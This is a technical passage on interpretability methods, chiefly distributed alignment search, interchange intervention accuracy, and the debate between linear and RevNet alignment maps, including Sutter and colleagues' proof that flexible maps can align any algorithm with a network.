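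The alignments also remained accurate when the prompt changed. A map trained with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 worked equally well with 2.51 and 5.51 (94% and 95%), and adding irrelevant sentences to the start of the prompt lowered the best IIA for both boundaries only from 86% to 83%. As a control, Wu and colleagues ran the method on the first layer of a LLaMA with random weights. The best IIA there was 69%, barely above the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and it fell to 0% when they changed the prompts in the same ways.

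### Linear maps against other features

The Alpaca study compared algorithms, but not ways of choosing features. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared DAS with four alternatives for choosing features, across several models and tasks. Three of them start from ready-made features and train only a mask that selects some of them. These features are single neurons, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each vector with a few active features from a long list. The fourth swaps the whole vector.

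In the multiple-choice task, the prompt states an object's colour and asks for the letter of the matching option. The algorithm finds the position of the right option, then fetches its letter. A second task asks for facts about cities, and a swap must change one fact, such as the country, without changing the others. A third is two-digit addition, where the variable is whether to carry a one. The table shows IIA in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. At each layer, Mueller and colleagues used the best of a few token positions.

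| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of right option | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Letter of right option | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
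| Carried one | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average in every row, as expected, since no other method trains the features themselves on the task, but it does not always lead at the best layer. On school science questions in Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model, DAS reached 94% for the answer letter, while a mask over neurons reached 99%. As in the equality network, a linear map at least as good as the neurons must exist, so DAS either failed to find it or used the wrong intervention size, which Mueller and colleagues fixed in advance for each variable.

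The best layers and tokens differ between variables. In Gemma-2 2B, DAS could isolate the position of the right option in the middle layers, first at the token of the correct letter and then at the last token, and it could isolate the letter at nearly every layer. The country of a city was clearest at layers 18 and 19 when the source prompt also asked about a city. When the source was a Wikipedia sentence that only mentioned the city, scores were lower, and the useful signal was at the end of the city's name in the middle layers.

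A shared task built on the benchmark has since produced higher scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team extended DAS in two ways, first by passing the features through a tanh, a function that squashes large values, and second by adding a small neural network during training. In Llama-3.1 8B, these extensions raised the best-layer IIA for country from 64% to 79% and 78% respectively, and for continent from 83% to 89%. With the tanh version, IIA for the carried one stayed at 65%.

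These gains don't establish that the model stores countries in a non-linear code. The neural network was active only in training, so it may just have helped the search find a better map. Arad and colleagues, citing Sutter and colleagues, also warn that expressive maps can find features that the model lacks, and call for more controls.

### Variables that move

Several experiments follow a variable from token to token. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) trained one-dimensional linear maps at every layer and position of four models. In a sentence such as "The men near the cabinet are", the variable is whether the subject is plural. Swapping its value worked at early positions in early layers, at middle positions in middle layers and at the final position in late layers. This pattern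 held for all three grammatical constructions they tested. They measured the change in the odds of the two verb forms rather than IIA.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines how models reassemble words split into several tokens. In five-token words, each intermediate position passed information on within a window of only two or three layers, and the window moved one layer deeper with each position. A test of a single position across layers would therefore show a brief peak and then a fall.

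Movement between tokens is less certain in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025). In three models, IIA for the first sentence of a prompt started high and then fell steeply with depth. The paper's hypothesis is that the information passes to the full stop within the first four layers. If so, the results of setting tokens to zero would be expected to change gradually over those layers, but they did not.

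A variable can also be in two places at once, so that changing only one of them is not enough. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B short stories in which one character may or may not see what another does. Swapping the vectors of the sentence that states whether the character sees this changed the answer up to layer 23. Swapping the vectors of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31 neither swap worked alone, but swapping both together worked throughout.

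Prakash and colleagues attribute the gap to a mechanism they call a lookback. The model puts one copy of a reference next to the information it may need later and another copy at the token that will need it. Attention then finds the information by matching the two copies. Replacing only one copy breaks the match. These experiments swapped whole vectors, so the failure was not caused by the linearity of a map.

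*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) describes a more extreme case. The prompts contained several worked examples of a task, and a probe could identify the task from the activations with 100% accuracy. Yet swapping the activations at one position never transferred the task, at any of 28 layers. Swapping them at the output tokens of all the examples at layer 8 transferred it in 96% of trials when the two tasks had compatible formats. The success rate fell sharply by layer 12, possibly because the information had moved to positions outside the swap.

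*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a second network to choose the positions. Given a description such as "the country of a city", this network selects tokens in the base and the source and a linear subspace to swap between them. The comparison method always intervenes at the last token of the name. The score for each method averages how often a swap changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts unchanged, so an intervention that does nothing gets 50%. On Llama3-8B, HyperDAS averaged 84.7% over five kinds of entity, and the fixed-token method averaged 76.0%. For cities, both methods peaked around layer 15.

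The decline after layer 15 doesn't show that the model has lost the fact, because the fact could have moved to the last token, where neither method intervened. Sun and colleagues hid the end of the base prompt from HyperDAS, starting at the mention of the fact, so that it couldn't simply check which fact the prompt asked for. This also kept HyperDAS from intervening on the last token, and the fixed-token method never tried it.

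The tokens HyperDAS selected partly support this reading. At layers 7, 15 and 29, it took the source value from the name's tokens. At layer 15 it also inserted the value at the name in the base prompt, but at layer 29 it often selected punctuation in prompts formatted as computer data. At that depth, the name's vector may still contain the fact even though changing the vector no longer affects the output. Sun and colleagues are more cautious about interpreting these selections, because a powerful search might steer the model through a site that doesn't normally store the fact.

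### Merging into the answer

At the last token, it is important to test whether the swapped vector carries an intermediate variable or just the answer, because the two are easy to confuse. Swapping the whole vector at the last token of the last layer always transfers the source's answer, so the whole-vector method scores 100% for the answer letter in the benchmark.

Prakash and colleagues tested whether the last token's vector holds the answer itself or a pointer to the answer's place in the story, using pairs of stories for which the two possibilities predict different outputs. In one pair, the answer was "coffee" for the base story and "tea" for the source story. When they replaced the base's last-token vector with the source's after layer 56, the model output "tea". Between layers 34 and 52, the same swap gave "beer", the drink in the base story at the place where "tea" stood in the source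 story. In those layers, the vector therefore held a pointer to a place in the story, and the model had not yet retrieved the drink.

This is the closest parallel to the drop in the equality network, because an intermediate variable at one position controls the output for many layers and then stops. The change happens in layers 52 to 56, but the experiment does not show whether the model erases the pointer or keeps it without using it.

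Some pairs of inputs do not distinguish a pointer from an answer. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested models on questions such as "Who loves pie?" after long lists of people and foods. In a version of Gemma-2 2B, the last token at layers 16 to 18 held the information needed to find the right person. One kind of pointer led directly to a particular word, so swapping it predicted the same output as swapping the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed a further experiment to establish that this pointer existed. Unlike a copied answer, such a pointer works only if the word appears in the base input.

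The addition task shows how poorly chosen inputs can produce a false success. When base and source inputs differed only in whether they required carrying a one, DAS seemed to find the carry variable at the last token in the middle layers of Llama-3.1 8B. But in those pairs, the carry also determined how the tens digit of the answer changed. With randomly chosen pairs, the alignment failed completely. Mueller and colleagues think the map had probably found the tens digit. They leave open whether the model has no carry variable or stores it non-linearly.

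In Alpaca, the merging was gradual enough to see. Wu and colleagues took maps trained on "yes" and "no" and applied them to prompts that asked for "True" and "False". The best IIA was still 83%, but IIA fell in the top layers at the last token. The maps there had apparently aligned with something tied to the words "yes" and "no", while the maps in lower layers had aligned with boundary checks that did not depend on the wording.

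### How much of the network is left

A variable can also stop affecting the output because too few operations remain to use it. There is no attention after the last layer of a transformer, so a swap there at any position except the last has no effect on the next token. The pointers to options and drinks have a similar limit at the last token. The model needs attention to look up the item a pointer refers to, so changing the pointer after the last lookup can't fetch a different item. Averages over layers, like those for the position of the right option, include these late layers and so understate how well linear maps work in the layers where the model uses the variable.

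Linear swaps can still work in late layers when the task needs no lookup. After LLaMA's last layer, only a rescaling and a linear step remain, and the choice between "yes" and "no" depends on a sum of contributions from base and source, as in the equality network. Such a sum can be used to tell whether two truth values are both true, but not to tell reliably whether they are equal. For example, if each boundary check adds 1 when it passes and subtracts 2 when it fails, the total is positive only when both pass. Linear swaps of Alpaca's boundary checks could therefore work even at the end of the network.

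## Non-linear maps on the equality network and a second logic task

The drop in layer three of the equality network disappeared when Sutter and colleagues replaced the linear maps with reversible networks (RevNets). But only a linear step of the network remains after a swap in layer three, and a linear step cannot compare two truth values, so the map must compute part of the algorithm itself.

### How a RevNet bends the space

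It must be possible to recover an alignment map's input from its output. RevNets have this property, though they were originally designed to save memory. Training an ordinary network requires storing each layer's activations until the error signal has passed back through that layer. *The Reversible Residual Network* (Gomez, Ren and colleagues, 2017) introduced layers whose input can be computed from their output, so most activations can be discarded and recomputed later.

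A RevNet layer splits its vector into two halves, m and n, and computes

m′ = m + F(n)  
n′ = n + G(m′)

where F and G are small neural networks. Two subtractions recover the input:

n = n′ − G(m′)  
m = m′ − F(n)

F and G don't have to be invertible, because the inverse only recomputes their outputs and subtracts them. Suppose each half is a single number, with m = 2 and n = 3. F squares its input, which loses the sign, and G doubles its input. Then m′ = 2 + 9 = 11 and n′ = 3 + 22 = 25. The inverse first recovers n = 25 − 22 = 3, then m = 11 − 9 = 2.

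F and G determine how a layer transforms the space. If both always return zero, nothing moves. If they are linear, each step is a shear, which slides points sideways in proportion to their height. Three successive shears can rotate the plane, so RevNets can imitate linear maps. If F is non-linear, the distance a point slides is no longer proportional to its height, and straight lines become curves.

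A single step still can't reorder points with the same n, because it shifts them all by the same distance. Reordering them takes further steps in which the halves swap roles. The number of layers (depth) determines how many such steps the map has, and the number of hidden units in F and G (width) determines how intricate the pattern of shifts in one step can be.

Gomez and colleagues took the additive design from an earlier model called NICE, which can represent only maps that preserve volume. A RevNet of any depth can therefore magnify a small difference in one direction only by shrinking differences in another. In practice, the design has little effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a 110-layer RevNet misclassified 5.76% of images, compared with 5.74% for an ordinary network of the same depth and size. On the much larger ImageNet, the error rates were 23.10% and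 23.01%.

The RevNets that Sutter and colleagues used are large compared with the equality network, which has 832 weights and biases by their formulas. A rotation of the network's sixteen activations has 120 free parameters. If F and G each have one hidden layer, a RevNet with ten layers of width 16 has about 5,600 parameters, nearly seven times as many as the network.

### Results on the equality network

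For their main comparison, Sutter and colleagues used that ten-layer RevNet with intervention sizes of 1, 2 and 8, and highlighted the best of ten runs. The RevNet reached near-optimal IIA for the both-equalities and left-equality algorithms in all three layers. On the first-argument algorithm, it stayed near 50% and did no better than the other maps.

Sutter and colleagues observe that linear maps seem to show where in the network a variable sits, because they find it in one layer but not in another. These differences between layers disappear with RevNets, so an experimenter who started with RevNets would have had no reason to call the first layer special.

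They also varied the map's size, using single-layer RevNets of width 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, and averaged the results over five seeds. For both equality algorithms, IIA rose with width and with intervention size. For the first-argument algorithm, average IIA stayed between 49 and 52% at every setting.

The effect of intervention size reflects a limit of the small maps. V₁ is a single truth value, so an ideal map would do as well with one coordinate as with eight. A narrow RevNet with one layer can't gather all the information about V₁ that the network uses into a single coordinate, so it does better with more. The IIA in these experiments therefore depends on what the map can compute as well as on what the layer contains.

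### Who compares the equalities in layer three

After a swap, the altered coordinates pass through the inverse map and then through the readout. With a linear map in layer three, both stages are linear, so IIA cannot exceed about 75%. With a RevNet, the inverse map is a ten-layer non-linear network, and the readout adds only a linear step after it.

That combination is a powerful classifier. *i-RevNet* describes a network that is invertible up to its final projection onto the classes and that learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Comparing two truth values is far easier. Training also steers the map towards making this comparison, because gradient descent changes only the map, and the error depends only on whether the final output is right.

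In the earlier example of a layer that holds only the answer a and V₁ (with true as +1 and false as −1), a non-linear map could do this by multiplication. It would send (a, V₁) to (V₁, aV₁), which equals (V₁, V₂), and its inverse would multiply V₁ and V₂ to recover a.

A RevNet can't use exactly this formula. It can only add, and the formula isn't invertible at V₁ = 0, where every value of a gives the same result. But the layer contains only four points, and two RevNet layers can convert those exactly. They take four steps, each of which changes one number by an amount that depends only on the other:

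1. Add 4 to the first number if the second is −1.
2. Add 1 to the second number if the first is −1 or 5.
3. Subtract 6 from the first number if the second is 0, or 2 if the second is −1.
4. Subtract 1 from the second number if the first is −1.

| Start: (a, V₁) | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4: (V₂, V₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 1) |
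| (1, −1) | (5, −1) | (5, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

Suppose both pairs match in the base input, so its activations are (1, 1) and its coordinates (V₂, V₁) are also (1, 1). In the source input, the first pair differs. Copying V₁ from source to base gives the coordinates (1, −1). These are in the last row of the table, and undoing the four steps gives the activations (−1, −1). The readout uses the first number and outputs "false", as the algorithm predicts. Every swap produces coordinates listed in one of the four rows, so IIA is 100%.

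The map's inverse compares V₁ with V₂. Checking whether the altered activations look natural wouldn't expose this, because the network also produces (−1, −1) on real inputs whose first pair differs and whose second pair matches.

The high IIA in layer three shows that the layer still contains both equalities. If the base's second pair matches, the right output after a swap of V₁ is "true" exactly when the source's first pair matches, so a map that gets nearly all such cases right must carry V₁ in the coordinates it swaps. If the source's first pair matches, the right output is "true" exactly when the base's second pair matches, so the coordinates that stay behind must carry V₂. Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on interventions not used in training, so the map didn't just memorise cases. This counts against the simplest explanation for the fall in IIA under linear maps, that the network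 discards V₁ once it has computed the answer. Enough of V₁ remains for a RevNet to recover, whether or not the network uses it further.

In layers one and two, either the map or the network could make the comparison, because ReLUs still follow these layers. A high IIA from a RevNet doesn't show which one did. Rotations can't compare two truth values, so when they reached 100% IIA in layer one, the later layers must have made the comparison.

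### Why the RevNet cannot swap the first object

If RevNets can do so much of the computation themselves, their failure on the first-argument algorithm needs explaining. A successful swap of the first object, x₁, must make the network respond as if the source's first object were paired with the base's second. Sutter and colleagues had proved that, under certain assumptions, a perfect map exists for any algorithm, so they looked for an assumption that the equality network might violate.

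Sutter and colleagues first checked whether the RevNet had overfitted, which would give high IIA on the training set and low IIA on new examples. But with the usual 1,280,000 training interventions, IIA didn't exceed 55% even on the training set. When they cut the training set to 1,000 interventions, training IIA rose above 99%, so the RevNet could fit a small number of separate cases but didn't find a rule that covered the full set. They conclude that it probably lacks the capacity for the complicated function their proof describes.

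The network might also have lost the identity of the first object, so that no map could recover it. This is unlikely, because their check for collisions found no two inputs with the same activations in any hidden layer. But the distances between activations suggest that recovering the first object is much harder than recovering an equality. The next table compares three kinds of input pairs by their smallest distance, given as a multiple of the smallest distance between two inputs with the same V₁ and V₂.

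| Where | Same V₁ and V₂ | V₁ or V₂ differs | Answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| Layer 1 | 0.0006 | 19 times | 42 times |
| Layer 2 | 0.0005 | 27 times | 71 times |
| Layer 3 | 0.0003 | 45 times | 270 times |

At the input, the closest pairs with different answers are roughly twice as far apart as the closest pairs that share both variables. This ratio grows at every layer, reaching roughly 270 by layer three. The equality algorithms only require a map to separate inputs whose variables differ. The first-argument algorithm also requires it to separate inputs that share both variables but contain different objects, which are the inputs the network places closest together.

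Most of this squeezing happens in the first layer. That layer only multiplies the input by a weight matrix, so the distance between two sets of activations depends only on the difference between their inputs. The closest inputs were 0.085 apart, and the closest first-layer activations were 0.0006 apart. The matrix must therefore shrink some differences between inputs by a factor of about 150 or more.

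The most likely candidates are differences that don't matter for the task. Whether x₁ equals x₂ depends on x₁ − x₂ and not on x₁ + x₂, so the network can shrink the sums without making mistakes. Layer one would then encode the difference clearly and the sum only faintly. Copying x₁ requires both, since x₁ is half the sum plus half the difference. This also fits Geiger and colleagues' earlier finding that the part of layer one that controls V₁ does not contain a copy of the first object.

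If the weight matrix is invertible, a fairly simple map for layer one still exists. Multiplying by the inverse matrix recovers all four objects, so one can replace x₁ and then multiply by the original matrix again. This map is linear, although it is generally not a rotation. So "insufficient capacity" may not be the full explanation in that layer. Gradient descent could also have failed to find the map, which must magnify some differences more than a hundredfold, and a RevNet can do this only by shrinking others. Sutter and colleagues saw a further sign that training the network makes the first object harder to reach. In partly trained networks, RevNets achieved some alignment with the first-argument algorithm, mainly in layer three, but this faded in the second half of the network's training.

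RevNets of this size therefore can't align every algorithm with a trained network. But their failure to align the first-argument algorithm is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. The RevNet had difficulty separating inputs whose representations the network had pushed close together, and a larger map or a better search might separate them.

### The distributive-law task

In the equality task, the final step of the algorithm is a comparison, which no linear readout can carry out after a linear swap. Sutter and colleagues also studied a task without this complication. The input is six objects of four numbers each. Call the three equalities E₁ (x₁ = x₂), E₂ (x₃ = x₄) and E₃ (x₅ = x₆). The correct answer is

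(E₁ AND E₂) OR (E₂ AND E₃).

By the distributive law of logic, this is the same as E₂ AND (E₁ OR E₃). The two ways of writing the answer suggest two algorithms:

- The And-Or-And algorithm has the high-level variables "E₁ AND E₂" and "E₂ AND E₃", and outputs "true" if at least one of them is true.
- The And-Or algorithm has the high-level variables "E₂" and "E₁ OR E₃", and outputs "true" if both are true.

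The network has three hidden layers of 24 neurons and answers every test example correctly. For each algorithm, a third of the interventions swapped the first variable, a third swapped the second, and a third swapped both. Sutter and colleagues chose the inputs so that the swap changes the algorithm's output half the time. An intervention that does nothing therefore scores 50%.

With linear maps, And-Or had higher IIA than And-Or-And, especially in the later layers, where And-Or-And fell towards 50%. RevNets with ten layers of width 24 removed this difference and achieved almost perfect IIA everywhere.

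The 75% ceiling from the equality task can't explain why And-Or-And failed in the last hidden layer. A linear readout can combine a source part and a base part into an OR. If each part adds 2 when its variable is true and subtracts 1 when it is false, the total is positive exactly when at least one variable is true. A linear readout can also compute an AND, as in the example of Alpaca's boundary checks. So linear swaps could in principle score 100% on either algorithm in layer three if the layer holds the right variables.

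It may not hold them, because the network can solve the task without ever computing "E₁ AND E₂". Code each equality as 1 if true and 0 if false. The answer is then "true" exactly when

E₁ + 2E₂ + E₃ > 2.5.

A last hidden layer that keeps the three equalities in separate directions therefore needs only a linear readout. And-Or works perfectly with linear maps in such a layer, because swapping the direction for E₂ replaces its first variable, and swapping the directions for E₁ and E₃ together replaces its second.

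And-Or-And, by contrast, can't work perfectly in that layer under any linear map. To see why, let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the readout's weights for the three equalities and t the threshold. A linear swap divides each weight into a part that applies to the source, s, and a part that applies to the base, b, so that s₂ + b₂ = w₂ and likewise for the others. Now copy the variable "E₁ AND E₂" from source to base in three cases:

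1. In the source, only E₁ and E₂ are true. In the base, nothing is. The output should be "true", so s₁ + s₂ > t.
2. In the source, nothing is true. In the base, only E₂ and E₃ are. The output should again be "true", so b₂ + b₃ > t.
3. In the source, only E₁ is true. In the base, only E₃ is. The output should be "false", so s₁ + b₃ < t.

Adding the first two conditions gives s₁ + b₃ + w₂ > 2t. The network's normal answer is "false" when only E₂ is true, so w₂ < t. Therefore s₁ + b₃ > t, which contradicts the third condition.

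A network like this would give And-Or a higher IIA than And-Or-And, as Sutter and colleagues observed. The argument implies that some swaps must fail, but not that IIA would be as low as 50%. Scores would also be low if the layer mostly held the finished answer, as in the equality network.

And-Or's performance in the later layers is less clear. Sutter and colleagues write in one passage that linear maps favour it there, and in another that it never achieves high IIA there. Both can be true if And-Or is ahead of its rival but well below 100%. In that case, the trained network doesn't keep the three equalities as neatly as the example above. The second passage also draws on a different experiment, which used one-layer RevNets. These reached near-perfect IIA for And-Or-And with a width of 4, but never reached perfect IIA for And-Or in layer two at any width.

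Sutter and colleagues suggest, based on these smaller maps and the course of training, that And-Or-And might be the network's real algorithm after all. With linear maps, its IIA in the last two layers rose early in training and then fell, while with RevNets it stayed near 100% throughout. They hypothesize that the network first stores the two variables in a simple form that linear maps can find, and later in a non-linear form that only RevNets can find.

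The same curves would appear if the network formed the two variables early in training and later switched to a shortcut like the weighted sum above. The RevNets' steady success doesn't show which explanation is right, because flexible RevNets also score highly on networks that have not learned the task.

### Networks trained to use a known algorithm

Nobody knows which algorithm an ordinary trained network uses, so it is hard to say whether linear maps or RevNets give the more accurate result. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained new networks to use one algorithm or the other. The training method, which Geiger and others published in 2022, reverses DAS by keeping the map fixed as the identity and training the network instead. Gradient descent changes the network until swapping chosen neurons has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

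Sutter and colleagues assigned twelve of the 24 neurons in layer two to each variable. A quarter of the training examples contained no intervention, and the rest were split evenly between swaps of the first variable, the second, and both. The trained networks solved the task with over 99.9% accuracy. They then froze the networks and tested both algorithms with all three kinds of map. The table gives the approximate IIA in layer two.

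| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | Identity and linear maps | RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | 100% | Near 100% |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | 75% | Near 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or | 100% | 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | 65% | 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times. The wrong algorithm scored 65% or 75%, well above the 50% of a useless intervention, so a score in that range is poor evidence that a network partly implements an algorithm. With RevNets, both algorithms scored almost the same, so the scores did not show which one the network had learned.

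This comparison is fairer to linear maps than most, but it also favours them because the training method placed each variable in its own group of neurons, the simplest arrangement for a linear map. The result shows that linear maps can detect an algorithm when the network stores its variables linearly, but the comparison doesn't test whether they can do so when the variables are stored in a curved form.

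The network trained on And-Or-And also helps explain how RevNets succeed on the wrong algorithm. Both variables of And-Or-And are false when only E₁ is true and when only E₂ is true, so a layer that held only those variables would have identical activations for these two base inputs. Under And-Or, however, copying a true E₂ into each input should change the first output to "true" and leave the second "false".

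No map can produce two different outputs from identical activations and the same inserted value. The RevNet's near-perfect IIA for And-Or therefore depends on layer two still containing details of the individual equalities, even though the algorithm the network was trained to use doesn't require them after that point.

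## Untrained networks and the proof that any algorithm can be aligned

RevNets aligned both And-Or and And-Or-And with networks trained to use only one of them. Those networks had learned the task, but Sutter and colleagues also measured high IIA when they tested RevNets on untrained networks with random weights. They proved that if any invertible function can serve as an alignment map, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that together meet five assumptions.

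### Equality networks with random weights

Sutter and colleagues trained equality networks from random weights for two passes over about a million examples. Before and during this training, they fitted linear maps and RevNets to align layer one with the both-equalities algorithm, using an intervention size of eight. On the untrained network, the most flexible RevNet exceeded 80% IIA on new interventions. Simpler maps did worse at first and improved as the network learned. On the distributive-law task, RevNets also often exceeded 80% IIA on untrained networks.

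A useless intervention scores 50%, and RevNets score more than 30 points above that on a network that can't do the task. Their score of nearly 100% on a trained network is therefore weaker evidence that the network implements the algorithm than the 50-point gain suggests. The IIA of linear maps rises with training because they depend on the network to test whether objects match and to compare the results.

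It is less obvious how any map can get over 80% of interventions right when the network's ordinary answers are right only about half the time. Converting activations into new coordinates and back changes nothing, so a map can't correct those answers. Suppose the coordinates for V₁ held only its truth value. Copying V₁ between two inputs that agree on it would leave the base input's activations unchanged, so the network would give its ordinary answer, which is wrong about half the time. Two inputs agree on V₁ half the time, so about a quarter of these swaps would fail. A third of the interventions swap both variables and fail less often, but overall IIA still couldn't exceed about 79%.

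The RevNet can exceed this limit because its coordinates hold more than truth values. The layer has sixteen neurons, and at an intervention size of eight the two variables take up all sixteen coordinates. Since the map is invertible, those coordinates must also hold everything else the layer encodes about the input. Nearly every swap therefore produces a combination of coordinates that no real input has. Training can shape the map to convert these combinations into activations that produce the right output.

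In untrained networks, Sutter and colleagues found later layers easier to align than earlier ones, the reverse of the pattern that linear maps show after training. A likely reason is that fewer random layers separate the map from the output. From layer one, the map has to control the output through two more layers of random weights. After layer three, it only has to put the activations on the correct side of the linear readout's boundary. Differences in IIA between layers can therefore reflect how easily a map can control the output from each layer, even when no layer holds the variable in a form the network uses.

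### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem covers every interchange intervention whose inserted values come from real inputs. For any algorithm and any network, it guarantees invertible maps, one per layer, under which all these interventions give the output the algorithm predicts. It rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could put them in a list, even an endless one. All finite texts qualify, as do all digital images of a given size.
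2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one set of activations that makes the readout produce it without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

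The third assumption can fail in language models. Their last layer usually has far fewer coordinates than the vocabulary has tokens, so some tokens might never get the highest score, whatever the activations. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely happens in practice. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) supports the assumption for the layers before the step that scores tokens, by proving that modern transformers can almost always produce any final activations from some choice of input vectors. Users can't choose those vectors freely because they have to type text, but an alignment map can set activations to any values.

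### How the proof works

A small example contains the main idea. Suppose a network receives only four inputs, and one of its layers has two coordinates. The map assigns each input its own number and uses that number for both coordinates:

| Input | First pair | Second pair | Correct answer | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | match | match | true | (1, 1) |
| 2 | match | differ | false | (2, 2) |
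| 3 | differ | match | false | (3, 3) |
| 4 | differ | differ | true | (4, 4) |

Let the first coordinate stand for V₁. If the base is input 4 and the source is input 1, copying V₁ gives the coordinates (1, 4). No input has these coordinates, so the definition of an alignment map doesn't specify which activations they correspond to. The algorithm predicts "false", because the first pair now matches and the second doesn't. The inverse map can therefore send (1, 4) to any unused activations for which the readout outputs "false".

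There are twelve such mixed pairs, and each can have its own destination. All twelve interventions then give the right output, even if the network has never compared anything. Changing only the destinations aligns a different algorithm with the same network.

When the base and source are the same input, the intervention changes nothing and the network gives its ordinary answer. The proof requires a network that solves the task because this answer must be correct. If the network in the example answered "true" to everything, it would be wrong on inputs 2 and 3, and IIA would be 14/16, or 87.5%.

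The full proof has to show that there are enough numbers and destinations for the map. Countably many inputs produce countably many sets of activations, and a single real-valued coordinate has uncountably many values, so every set of activations can have a unique value in every coordinate. The mixed combinations are countable too. The third assumption provides their destinations by supplying at least one set of activations for each output. Because the network is continuous, all sufficiently similar activations give the same output, and there are uncountably many of them. Removing the countably many activations that real inputs produce leaves uncountably many for the mixed combinations.

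If the algorithm's variables belong to different layers, Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer. The spare coordinate in each layer preserves the information about earlier swaps that the construction needs in the next layer.

Such a map is essentially a lookup table. The coordinate labelled V₁ identifies the entire input, and the table stores the algorithm's answer for every possible swap. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each output. The definition also doesn't require the map to be continuous, so two almost identical sets of activations can have completely different coordinates.

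### Where the proof and the experiments differ

The theorem does not strictly apply to the equality network because its inputs are real numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, which are uncountable. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that such inputs break the first assumption. The argument does apply to any finite sample of inputs, since a finite set is countable, so a perfect map exists for the interventions in a given training set as long as the other assumptions hold. This fits the earlier finding that a RevNet could align the first-argument algorithm on 1,000 training interventions but not on 1.28 million.

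Computers also store numbers with limited precision. A 32-bit number has about four billion possible values, far too few to give a distinct value to every input made of sixteen such numbers. The construction is therefore mathematically possible, but a researcher could not store it in full.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find a suitable map or that a map found on some inputs will work on others. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. But the RevNets in their experiments succeeded on interventions that were not in their training data, which a lookup table couldn't do. On untrained equality networks, the RevNets must have learned something general about when two objects match and done most of the computation themselves.

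The experiments also succeed on untrained networks, which violate the fifth assumption because they don't solve the task. This is possible because the proof requires correct answers on ordinary inputs only for interventions that leave the activations unchanged. Such interventions hardly ever occur when base and source are random vectors, so IIA doesn't show that the network gets ordinary inputs wrong.

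The experiments are more worrying for researchers than the theorem because gradient descent found RevNets that work on untrained networks, using the same procedure that researchers would use to test a trained one. One could dismiss a lookup table, by contrast, as something no one would ever find.

### Whether transformers keep every input distinct

The second assumption is also relevant to why linear maps lose variables. If two inputs that differ in V₁ produced the same activations in a deep layer, no map could recover V₁ from that layer.

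Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely maps different inputs to different activations in every layer, provided the activations of all tokens are taken together. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) extended this result to trained models and to the last token's final activations alone, from which the model predicts the next token.

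Nikolaou and colleagues take two different prompts and treat the distance between their last-token activations as a function of the model's weights. In a standard transformer this function is analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that random weights have no chance of landing on it. They construct one setting of the weights at which the distance isn't zero, so it can't be zero everywhere. They then show that a step of gradient descent can't move a spread-out range of possible weights into such a thin set, so the two activations stay distinct through any finite number of steps.

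The result assumes a finite context length and smooth functions inside the network, so it doesn't cover the equality network, whose ReLUs have a kink at zero. It also doesn't rule out collisions created on purpose, for example by giving two tokens identical input vectors.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in existing models. They compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found that no two were identical. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They found no collisions there either, nor when they stored the weights at lower precision. The smallest distances grew with depth. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, the closest pair of prompts was 0.005 apart in the first layer and 3.975 apart in the last.

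When a linear map loses a variable in a deep layer of a language model, the layer therefore almost always still contains the information. But, as in the equality network, the remaining difference in activations may be too small for the readout to use, and a flexible map can amplify it until the output depends on it.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but one who allows every invertible map can align any algorithm with the network. Between these extremes, IIA tends to rise with the flexibility of the map, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much.

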